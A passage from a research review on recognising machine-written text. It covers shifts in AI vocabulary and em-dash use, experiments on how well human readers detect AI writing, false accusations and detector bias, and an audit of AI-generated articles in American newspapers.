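| "leveraging" | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 10.6% | 15.7% |

Of the 80 words, 30 became less common in 2025. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14,484 common words in 2.5 million research papers, rather than starting from a list of suspected AI words. They found 796 that surged after 2022, 71 that rose and then dropped, and 199 that declined. The declining words included "good", "happen" and "bigger", which suggests that a lack of plain words may also be a sign of AI text. The affected words are still a tiny part of scientific vocabulary.

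*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) extends the record to 2026 with papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell back to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. Of 17 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI, 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only six were still at double their old level in 2026. Anyone still looking for the 2024 words would miss much of the newer AI text.

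Researchers disagree about why "delve" became less common. Writers may have learned to delete it, or newer models may produce it less. Kosch and colleagues favour the second explanation because writers hiding their use of a chatbot would presumably have deleted "underscore" as well. Tests support this explanation, since GPT-5 inserts "delve" far less often than its predecessors when it edits a text.

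Other changes at CHI are harder to attribute. Between 2023 and 2026 the typical paper's sentences became slightly shorter and its words longer, partly because writers packed phrases into strings of nouns, turning "adaptation of the user interface" into "user interface adaptation". "Across" and "beyond" became more common. The shorter sentences match what Wikipedia's editors noticed in the newest chatbot text. But the words in CHI papers began getting longer around 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can at most have sped up that change.

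### The dash

The em dash became common in published text later than "delve" did. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, counted it in papers on medRxiv, where medical researchers post their work before peer review. Through 2023, about 4% of papers had at least one em dash in the discussion section, where researchers interpret their results. The share was 8.0% in 2024, 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. It did not rise in acknowledgements and statements about data, which researchers have little reason to polish with a chatbot.

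Press releases are closer to journalism. A second study, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), examined 146,239 releases from members of the United States Congress. The share with an unspaced em dash between words rose from about 13% in 2021–2023 to 24.8% in 2025. New staff who arrived after the 2024 election could have contributed to the rise, but the number of dashes also nearly doubled in the 224 offices that issued releases every year. One planned check failed because the program that removed the standard opening line, which contains its own dash, missed more of these lines than the plan allowed. Later checks suggest the missed lines don't explain the rise.

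By early 2026, at least one developer had reduced its models' use of em dashes. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics in February and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, while its newer GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one person used em dashes more often than any of the models.

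Freeburg thinks models learn to mark divisions with dashes from web pages written in Markdown, a formatting code, and that tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit. The Markdown part is speculative, and others blame nineteenth-century books, which are full of dashes. But the differences between models suggest that tuning matters a great deal. When Freeburg told the models not to use em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, while GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words. A reader who relies on dashes will therefore catch users of only some chatbots.

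### People pick up the words

The over-use ratio also falls if people start to use the words that a model over-uses. Unscripted speech is better evidence of this than writing, because a writer may have pasted the word from a chatbot. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended to April 2026, uses transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classed as spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the usage trends of other words that had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release.

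In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, and sports podcasts showed none. In science and technology, use of the word later fell to 15% below the estimate. A change in the models could explain a return to the old level, but a fall below it suggests that some speakers now avoid the word because people associate it with AI. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before.

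The researchers also tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's choice of words. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word in 58% of the descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot without noticing, but not that the effect lasts beyond a single session.

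*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also reports a moderate shift towards AI vocabulary in unscripted English, for some words but not others. Its explanation is more tentative, because some of these words may already have been growing more common, and LLMs may only have sped up the change. Either way, someone who says "meticulous" on a podcast may well write it too, so readers who treat the word as proof of AI will wrongly accuse more people as its use spreads.

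A cluster of AI words is still stronger evidence than any one of them. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 1.3% of biomedical papers with "delve" also contained "underscore" in 2022, compared with 59.3% in 2024. But this combination is now becoming less useful too, because "delve" has become rare again.

### What better style cannot supply

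Developers can remove a verbal habit once they know about it. Paech and colleagues built a program that scans a model's output for banned phrases. When it finds one, it goes back to where the phrase began, makes the phrase's first token less likely and has the model generate again from there. It can handle 8,000 banned phrases, and in one test it removed every "It's not X, it's Y". The researchers also trained Gemma to avoid banned phrases without the program, which cut them by 83–92% and left its writing about as good as before, as graded by GPT-5.

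Their own example shows the limits of the method. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the training makes "Elara" less likely and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" more likely. That improves a fairy tale, but in a news article the same training would replace Dr. Emily Carter, an invented expert, with another invented expert whose name looks less familiar.

Training against vagueness has the same problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra examples that marked the vague answer as worse, and the models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. A chatbot tuned with such a reward model should write more specific sentences. But if it has no facts about the footbridge, it can only be specific by inventing a date or sum of money, and a made-up detail is worse than a vague sentence.

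Only research can supply the missing facts, and either the model or the writer can do it. A chatbot that searches the web may find the reopening date and repair cost in the council's minutes. But if nobody has published that the lift on the station side needs a new motor, someone has to visit or phone the station and put the answer in the request.

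## How accurately can readers tell, and how often do they accuse human writers?

In early experiments, readers did little or no better than chance at telling machine-generated text from human writing. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers could not distinguish text by GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, from text by people. Training raised their accuracy only to about 55%, when guessing gives 50%. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported that 4,600 people judging self-introductions were right 50–52% of the time. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites both results but adds that accuracy seems to depend on the reader. Clark's readers had no practice with ChatGPT, which did not exist yet.

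### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues compared readers who had that kind of practice with readers who did not. They paired each of 150 human-written articles, most of them under 1,000 words, with a machine-generated article of similar length on the same subject, so that readers could not use the subject to tell them apart. They divided the 300 articles into five sets of 60, each half human-written and half machine-generated. Readers saw the articles in random order, without headlines, and did not know that they came in pairs. They judged whether each article was human-written or machine-generated and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Nobody told them which judgments were wrong.

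Nine people read the first set of articles, half of which were written by GPT-4o. The four inexperienced readers correctly flagged 56.7% of the machine-generated articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones. For the five experienced readers, the figures were 92.7% and 3.3%. A reader's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since both groups were sure of themselves, with average confidence ratings of 4.03 and 4.39.

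Writing skill did not make up for a lack of practice. The inexperienced group included a professional writer and an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author. Another member used chatbots every day, but not for writing.

Only the five experienced readers went on to the other four sets. The table shows how many of the 30 machine-generated articles in each set a reader caught, followed by how many of the 30 human-written ones the reader wrongly flagged:

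| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, signs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 / 1 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 29 / 2 | 27 / 7 |
| 2 | 29 / 0 | 24 / 9 | 26 / 3 | 27 / 3 | 26 / 3 |
| 3 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 4 | 27 / 2 | 29 / 4 | 30 / 3 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| 5 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 2 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Majority | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 29 / 0 | 30 / 0 |

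Results on the first set overstate the experienced readers' accuracy, because Russell and colleagues chose them partly by their scores on it. They chose one reader who had stood out in a pilot group of five. They then recruited ten more people who often used LLMs and had worked as editors or writers, and tested them on five of the hardest articles. They kept those who judged at least four of the five correctly and then scored at least 90% on the whole set. Only four of the ten qualified, so frequent use of a chatbot does not guarantee this level of skill. On the four later sets, which were not used to select them, the five readers averaged a true positive rate of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 6.2%.

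Individual results varied widely around those averages. Reader 3, misled by o1-pro's informal wording, caught only five of the 30 machine-generated articles in the fourth set and none in the fifth. Reader 2, who concentrated on AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly accused nine of the 30 human writers in the Claude set. Reader 1 made almost no mistakes until the last set, then wrongly accused seven of the 30 human writers. Because even an experienced reader's accuracy can vary this much, it is hard to know whether to trust an accusation from only one.

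Taking a majority vote removed nearly all of these errors. The majority was wrong about one of the 300 articles, o1-pro's piece on the search for a ninth planet, and never accused a human writer of using AI. Rewriting AI articles to hide the signs of a chatbot did not stop the majority from recognising them.

Simple probability explains much of this. Over all five sets, the readers wrongly accused human writers 5.6% of the time on average. If p is that rate and the readers make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of the five accuse the same human writer is

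10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.16%,

or about one in 600. The mistakes are probably not fully independent, since a human writer who likes the word "delve" may mislead several readers at once. But the readers did concentrate on different features. One attended to how well an article flowed, for example, and another to whether its quotations sounded natural.

The majority vote wrongly accused none of the 150 human-written articles, but its true error rate could still be as high as roughly 2%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 150 articles is 0.98^150, or about 5%. Few articles are ever checked by a panel of five. The researchers estimate that each reader managed 8 to 12 articles an hour, so five readers spent about half an hour in total on each article.

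Other researchers have found similar accuracy with different material. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 people judged texts from 16 collections in nine languages and were right 87.6% of the time on average. The researchers were looking for the upper limit of human accuracy, so the figure is better evidence of what good readers can do than of what most readers do.

### Experiments that found little or no ability

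Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a far larger group. They collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on the website JudgeGPT. Visitors read a fragment of news and used a slider to rate who had written it, scored from 0 (certainly a machine) to 1 (certainly a person), with 0.5 meaning undecided. Their ratings of human and machine writing did not differ detectably (p = 0.38), and the average rating for each of the six models was between 0.44 and 0.55.

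This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of people. About 98% of the fragments were machine-generated, so if the judgements split in the same proportion, only about 46 were of human writing. With so few, the test would often miss a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. A visitor with no skill who marked everything as machine-made would have been right 98% of the time. Fragments may also lack an ending, or a second quotation to compare with the first. The models were old, and the newest was GPT-4o, from 2024.

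The counts are also inconsistent. A total of 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each, but Loth and colleagues report that everyone judged at least five fragments and the median was 12. Until they explain the mismatch, the exact figures deserve little weight.

Some readers may also be more capable than these averages suggest. People who described themselves as more familiar with fake news tended to judge the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, which Loth and colleagues attribute to practice followed by fatigue.

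In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) asked readers whether articles were true rather than who wrote them. They had GPT-4o turn ten true articles from South African news outlets into disinformation about each article's main figure, keeping the tone and length. One false version added unnamed "senior government insiders" who attributed a police commissioner's accusations to a personal vendetta. They then asked 89 people, 56 of them South African, to rate all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

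The readers' average error was 52%, where 0% means every rating was at the correct end of the scale and 100% means every rating was at the wrong end. Someone who gave every article the same rating would have an error of exactly 50%, because whatever they lost on the true articles they would gain on the false ones. The average ratings were 3.26 for the true articles and 3.38 for the false ones, so readers found the false articles very slightly more believable.

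South Africans gave both true and false articles higher ratings than other readers did, so they came closer to the correct answer on the true ones and further from it on the false ones, but weren't much better at telling them apart. The false versions kept the tone of the human-written originals, so readers could infer little from the style. The experiment is mainly evidence that people can't recognise an invented claim just by reading it, even when it concerns their own country.

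In Tabach (2026), *Can Humans Detect AI?*, 21 people who could use a chatbot wrote opinion pieces on remote work, and about half of them saw a warning that an AI detector would scan the result. Tabach showed 251 judges pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which was "written by a human". In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer 54% of the time.

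The 54% is not an accuracy rate either, because both groups had the same chatbot and most writers pasted in its text almost word for word, so most pairs had no correct answer. The statistical test also makes the difference look more certain than it is, because it treated the 1,999 choices as independent although they concerned only 41 pieces of writing.

One writer never sent the chatbot a message, and the judges picked this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. This was the closest the experiment came to comparing human with machine writing, and it suggests that ordinary readers have some ability to tell them apart. But the result comes from one person, whose prose was full of contractions and personal phrasing, and judges might have picked a more formal writer's work as human less often.

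### Why the results differ

Readers' experience explains most of the disagreement. In Russell's study, experienced readers judged the articles well, while inexperienced readers given the same articles did no better than the people in the early experiments. A large study of the general public will therefore tend to find little ability to recognise AI text, even if some members of the public are very good at it.

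The kind of practice seems to matter too. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), some participants were told after each text whether they had been right, while others found out only at the end. Many began with wrong ideas about how rigid or readable AI text is. Immediate feedback corrected these ideas, made people more accurate and gave them a more realistic view of their own ability. Clark's readers had only guidelines, annotated examples or comparisons to learn from. People who edit chatbot drafts for a living get something closer to feedback, because they know where each draft came from.

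Length matters because a short text contains fewer cues. Suppose a chatbot produces a recognisable phrase once every 200 words on average, at random places. The chance of finding at least one in a text of n words is

1 − e^(−n/200),

which is about 26% for a 60-word fragment, 53% for 150 words and 97% for 700 words. Russell's articles averaged between 625 and 816 words in the different sets. In about three-quarters of Tabach's comparisons, the judges saw only the first 150 words of each piece, and those who answered within about ten seconds chose almost evenly between the two.

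How an experiment pairs texts also affects what it can measure. Russell's experiment used equal numbers of matched human and machine articles, so readers had as many chances to accuse a human writer as to identify machine writing. JudgeGPT included hardly any human writing for comparison, and most of Tabach's pairs compared one chatbot user with another.

Russell's experiment and JudgeGPT both included GPT-4o but got opposite results, so something other than the choice of model must have made the difference. Newer models may well be harder to recognise, though. The experienced readers' average confidence fell from 4.48 on the paraphrased articles to 4.21 on those by o1-pro, which OpenAI released at the end of 2024. Chatbots' vocabulary has changed since then, and readers who haven't kept up could do worse on articles published in 2026.

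Russell's experiment also did not set out to test articles that mix human and machine writing, since every article was supposed to be entirely one or the other. In an earlier experiment that Schlippe and colleagues cite, readers found the exact point where a machine took over from a person in only 23.4% of cases.

### How often an accusation is right

Half of the articles in Russell's experiment were machine-generated, a much higher share than most newspaper readers encounter. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimates the share in American newspapers at 9%. At that rate, 1,000 articles would include 90 written by machines and 910 written by humans.

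With the rates from the first set, an experienced reader catches about 83 of the 90 machine-written articles and accuses about 30 of the 910 human writers, so about 74% of her accusations are right. An inexperienced reader catches 51 and accuses 478 human writers, so only about 10% of her accusations are right. She would do almost as well by picking articles at random, since 9% of those would be machine-written.

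When an inexperienced reader accepts an article as human, her judgement is no more informative than when she suspects a machine wrote it. Of the 471 articles she accepts, 39 are machine-written, or about 8%. An experienced reader accepts about 887, and only seven of those are machine-written.

The next table shows the share of accusations that are correct at other base rates. The middle column uses the experienced readers' average true positive rate (86.9%) and false positive rate (5.6%) over all five sets. These averages are probably more realistic than the readers' results on the set that was partly used to select them.

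| Base rate | Experienced, first set | Experienced, all sets | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 14% | 1% |
| 9% | 74% | 61% | 10% |
| 50% | 97% | 94% | 52% |

A panel of five readers does better than a single reader. Russell's result is reasonably consistent with a panel wrongly accusing up to 2% of human writers. Even at that rate, about 83% of its accusations would be right if 9% of articles were AI-generated.

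When machine-written articles are uncommon, a reader improves the accuracy of her accusations more by accusing fewer human writers than by catching every machine-written article. If the experienced reader in the example caught all 90 machine-written articles instead of 83, the share of her accusations that are right would rise only from 74% to 75%. If she halved her false positive rate, it would rise to about 85%. She can lower that rate by accusing writers only when the evidence is strong, though she will then miss more machine-written articles. A cautious reader who catches 60% of them but accuses only 0.5% of human writers is right about 92% of the time when she makes an accusation.

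These calculations assume that all 90 articles resemble the wholly machine-generated ones in the experiment. If many of them mix human and machine writing, readers will probably miss more of them and be right less often when they accuse a writer of using AI.

### Human writers under suspicion

Reader 2's nine mistakes in the Claude set suggest that AI vocabulary in human prose is one source of wrongful accusations. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed Americans press releases supposedly by freelance writers and asked whether AI had written them. People had written them all, but to arouse suspicion the researchers had hand-edited half to sound more like a chatbot, changing "Meet friendly villagers", for example, to "Encounter affable villagers".

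Readers thought that AI had written between 35% and 42% of the releases, depending on the experiment and the supposed writer. The researchers had told them that the freelancers might have used AI, which probably made them more suspicious. Still, a few fancy synonyms were enough to increase suspicion of a text written without AI.

Kadoma and colleagues also varied the names and photographs to see whom readers suspected most. Readers suspected East Asian men more often than white American men (42.0% against 35.1%), although the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took writing style into account. Readers also suspected men more often than women (42.2% against 35.3%), but showed no clear difference between Black and white men.

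All three experiments used the same two white men's names, and readers suspected those profiles 42.2%, 40.2% and 35.1% of the time. That rate varied between experiments about as much as the rates for different groups varied within each one, so the study is weak evidence that readers single out people who seem foreign.

Readers were much less willing to hire any freelancer they suspected of using AI. Readers who thought a person had written the release put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 70–80 out of 100, but those who strongly suspected AI put it at about 40. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so some readers may have disliked a release first and blamed AI afterwards.

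The best-known evidence of unfairness to non-native writers concerns detectors, not human readers. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes how Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023 on 91 human-written essays from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now included a chatbot's edits.

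Many detectors of that time relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. If a language model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Perplexity is higher for less predictable texts, and a text whose every token had a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Writers with a small English vocabulary tend to choose common words, so their writing, like a chatbot's, has a low perplexity. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes Liang's experiment, reports that the same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of those essays, the detectors flagged many more of them.

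At least two newer detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays that students had submitted before ChatGPT's release. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less certain verdicts. Either detector's rate could also be higher among non-native speakers than across all applicants.

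An applicant who submits several essays also risks being wrongly flagged on each one. If the false positive rate is 1% and the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across four essays is 1 − 0.99⁴, or nearly 4%.

Style affects some detectors even when the writer and the content stay the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares the scores 13 detectors gave 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the AI score on some detectors and raised it on others.

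Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test in which 14 detectors correctly classified about 96% of human-written texts, but only 76% of human-written texts that a machine had translated into English. A reporter who writes a story in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it could therefore be accused of having AI write it. The accusation would be partly true of the wording but wrong about who gathered the facts.

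Autistic people have also reported false accusations, including a professor whose emails were mistaken for AI writing by their recipients. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested whether a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 was biased against autistic writers. It flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums about autism and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When the researchers cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, the detector is old, and the researchers could not confirm which writers were autistic. The study shows a slight bias in one program and leaves open whether human readers share it.

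Dibia's September 2026 study examines unprompted accusations in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestselling books on Amazon. An LLM that scored the reviews found that 38 of them (4.4%) expressed suspicion that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that was only 13 reviews of three books. It was below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history.

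Dibia could not establish which books contained AI text, so we don't know whether most of the accusations are right. Two are certainly wrong, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. In 2024, a reviewer accused a 2018 book of containing AI text, and in 2025 another wrote that a 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT".

Two of the 38 reviews did not mention AI. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence, eight mainly cited the style and seven mainly cited shallow content. Four relied mainly on poor writing, such as bad grammar, which Russell's experienced readers would have taken as a sign of a human writer. One reviewer suggested three explanations for a security guide: "AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

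Readers were also more likely to blame AI for a book's faults if the book was about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books about AI also accused the author of using it, compared with 4.4% of those for books on non-technical subjects. Books about AI may contain more machine-written text, but their readers are also already thinking about AI. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing. Reviewers who use it that way may be accusing human authors whose books really are shallow.

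A few accusations rested on firmer evidence than style. One reviewer of a gardening guide complained that its author did not exist and that it contained "photos of the wrong plants", claims that another buyer could check.

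## How much published journalism is machine-written, and does anyone check it?

The 9% base rate for American newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an audit led by Jenna Russell, who also led the experiment with experienced readers. The researchers started with a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that had a working feed of new articles. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they checked each feed about twice a week and downloaded up to 50 recent articles each time, collecting 186,507 in total. The sample leaves out print-only newspapers and most newspapers without a feed.

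The researchers then ran every article through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram splits a text into segments, estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote each one, and gives the whole text a label. It labelled 5.2% of the articles machine-generated and another 3.9% mixed, for a total of 17,059 flagged articles. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers, or about 4%, had any articles flagged.

### Small papers, weather reports and certain owners

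The share of flagged articles, counting both labels, varied widely:

| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Religion | 5.3% |
| Crime and justice | 5.2% |
| War and conflict | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

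Someone who reads only large newspapers therefore has much less reason for suspicion than the 9% figure suggests. If 1.7% of those papers' articles are machine-written, an experienced reader with the average error rates from Russell's experiment would be right in only about one in five accusations.

Most small newspapers don't use much AI either. The researchers found print circulation figures, mostly from 2019, for only about half of the papers. Among the 750 smaller ones, the average share of flagged articles was 8.5%, but half of these papers were below 3%, and a minority with very heavy use pulled up the average. The 24 large papers averaged 5.0%, and a test comparing the papers' ranks instead of their averages showed no significant difference between the two groups. At the Argonaut, one of the outlets with very heavy use, all the reporters turned out to be invented, and Pangram labelled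 all of their articles machine-generated.

AI use also varied by owner. Boone Newsmedia had the highest rate, 20.9%, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, which reported on the audit's first version. At Hearst's newspapers the rate was under 1%. Owners also used AI for different things. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports in Advance Publications' newspapers, and the company tells readers that it uses AI for these. At Boone, it flagged 67.7% of articles on science and technology and 55.7% of those on lifestyle and leisure. An editor can check a weather report against the official forecast in a minute, but a health or technology article takes much longer to check, so the overall figure of 9% combines uses with very different risks.

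Some newspapers may be using chatbots to reword other people's stories. The researchers searched their collection for articles that resembled each other. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the articles with almost identical wording machine-generated, compared with 14.3% of those that were only similar. The almost identical articles were often the same Associated Press report printed in several papers. The audit did not establish who had copied from whom.

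Most of the flagged articles in other languages were in Spanish. To test whether machine translation explained the high rate, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. In nearly every language, translation removed more flags than it added. In Spanish, 32 articles lost their flag and four gained one. Other translation programs might behave differently, but this result suggests that the Spanish-language papers were using chatbots to write or translating articles that a chatbot had already written.

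### Guest writers on the opinion pages

The researchers also tested 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 0.1% of those from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025. In the summer of 2025 it flagged about 4.5% of the three papers' opinion pieces but 0.7% of their news articles. The gap was widest at the *Washington Post* (5.5% against 0.6%) and narrowest at the *New York Times* (2.9% against 1.8%).

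About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, and most came from occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate among veteran columnists was below 0.5%. These contributors write outside the newsroom, so an editor sees only what they send in. A senator's article may also have passed through several assistants, any of whom could have used a chatbot.

In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) repeated the test a year later for the news site Semafor. Of 310 guest pieces the same three papers published over the previous month, Pangram rated ten as at least 80% machine-written and another 40 as partly machine-written. Those 50 pieces make up 16% of the total, but this figure can't be compared directly with the audit's 4.5%, which also covers staff columnists.

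Two of the ten show how little an AI label reveals about whether anyone checked the article. One was a *Wall Street Journal* article by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller, criticising the Treasury Secretary's interventions in the bond market. Pangram scored the article as 100% AI, and it contained the sentence "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management". Druckenmiller confirmed that he writes everything with AI and compared it to using a calculator. The newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece, saying that what matters is whether the argument is the contributor's own and whether he has the standing to make it.

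The other was a *Washington Post* column by the provost of Dartmouth College about cheating at universities, which Pangram also scored as 100% AI. The provost told Semafor that the ideas were his, that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar, and that the *Post* had edited the piece several times. The *Post* requires guest writers to confirm that they have not used AI. He may have understated ChatGPT's part, or a modest amount of rewriting may have been enough to produce a score of 100%. Either way, the column had an informed author and several rounds of editing, which a reader would not have guessed from Pangram's score alone.

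### How far to trust a flag

The researchers checked for false alarms by testing 5,029 of the opinion pieces published before December 2022, so hardly any could have been written with a chatbot. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.10%, and the true rate of false alarms probably lies between 0.04% and 0.23%. If the rate were the same for the news articles, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms.

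A detector's count can be too high because of false alarms or too low because of misses. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) mentions a study of recent scientific papers that allowed for both with a formula named after Rogan and Gladen. If p is the share of articles that the detector flagged, T its true positive rate and F its false positive rate, the real share is

(p − F) / (T − F).

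Pangram flagged 9.15% of articles. If it catches 97% of the articles in which writers used AI and wrongly flags 0.10% of the others, the real share is 9.3%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If it caught only 70%, the real share would be about 13%. But in the three national papers' news pages, Pangram flagged only 0.7% of articles, so a false positive rate of 0.10% would make about one flag in seven wrong, and a rate of 0.23% about one in three.

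This check used opinion pieces from national newspapers. Local sports results and weather reports follow fixed formulas, so Pangram might mistake them for machine writing more often. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that flags in 2022 were not concentrated in particular topics, but there were only five, too few to show much of a pattern. Their study of ten experienced local reporters is more convincing. They picked reporters with several flagged articles and collected their earlier work, 20,132 articles in all. Pangram flagged almost nothing that the ten had written before ChatGPT's release, so their ordinary style had clearly not set it off. It then flagged 15.7% of their articles in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025. For the heaviest user, it flagged 519 of 576 articles in 2025.

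Several other tests found that Pangram rarely flags human writing. The audit cites a false positive rate of 0.08% from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram on 495 passages that people had written before 2022, taken from blogs, fiction and scientific papers, and it flagged none. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram also flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents. These included several hundred essays by learners of English, whose writing detectors often wrongly flagged in 2023.

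How often Pangram misses AI text depends on how people use the chatbot. In Epoch AI's test, it caught all 297 passages that models had written from a simple request. When the models first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, it missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human-written research abstracts but missed 26% to 45% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. Chicago Booth, the business school's magazine, reports that in Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram and two rival detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words. A writer who takes some trouble can therefore avoid a flag, so the audit is more likely to have caught people who pasted in a chatbot's text unchanged.

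The researchers checked Pangram's labels by running a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-generated and 500 that it had labelled human-written. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the human-written articles but only 392 of the machine-generated ones, and classed the other 108 as human. If GPTZero was right about all 108, the share of machine-generated articles would be about 4.1% instead of 5.2%, which would still be thousands of articles.

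The meaning of a flag is less clear. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of human-written research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after a chatbot had lightly edited them. Pangram could therefore also flag an article by a reporter who gathered every fact herself and asked a chatbot to tidy her prose. The mixed label is even less informative, because the machine-written segments might come from a chatbot's summary of a meeting, a rewritten introduction or a copied press release.

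The mixed label also raises the risk of false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found a much higher false positive rate for Pangram when mixed verdicts counted as AI use. The newspaper audit counts them this way, but its check on the older opinion pieces used the same rule and produced only five false alarms.

Machine wording can also enter an article through the people it quotes. The researchers tested long quotations separately and found at least one that looked machine-written in 1,376 articles, 973 of which Pangram had labelled human-written. In one of these, a reporter for the *Calexico Chronicle* quoted an official who called a grant for shade trees "an important step forward in our efforts". The reporter had probably received the remark by email and had no reason to think a chatbot had worded it. Quotations that sound alike are therefore a less reliable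 sign of a machine-written article in real newspapers than they were in Russell's experiment.

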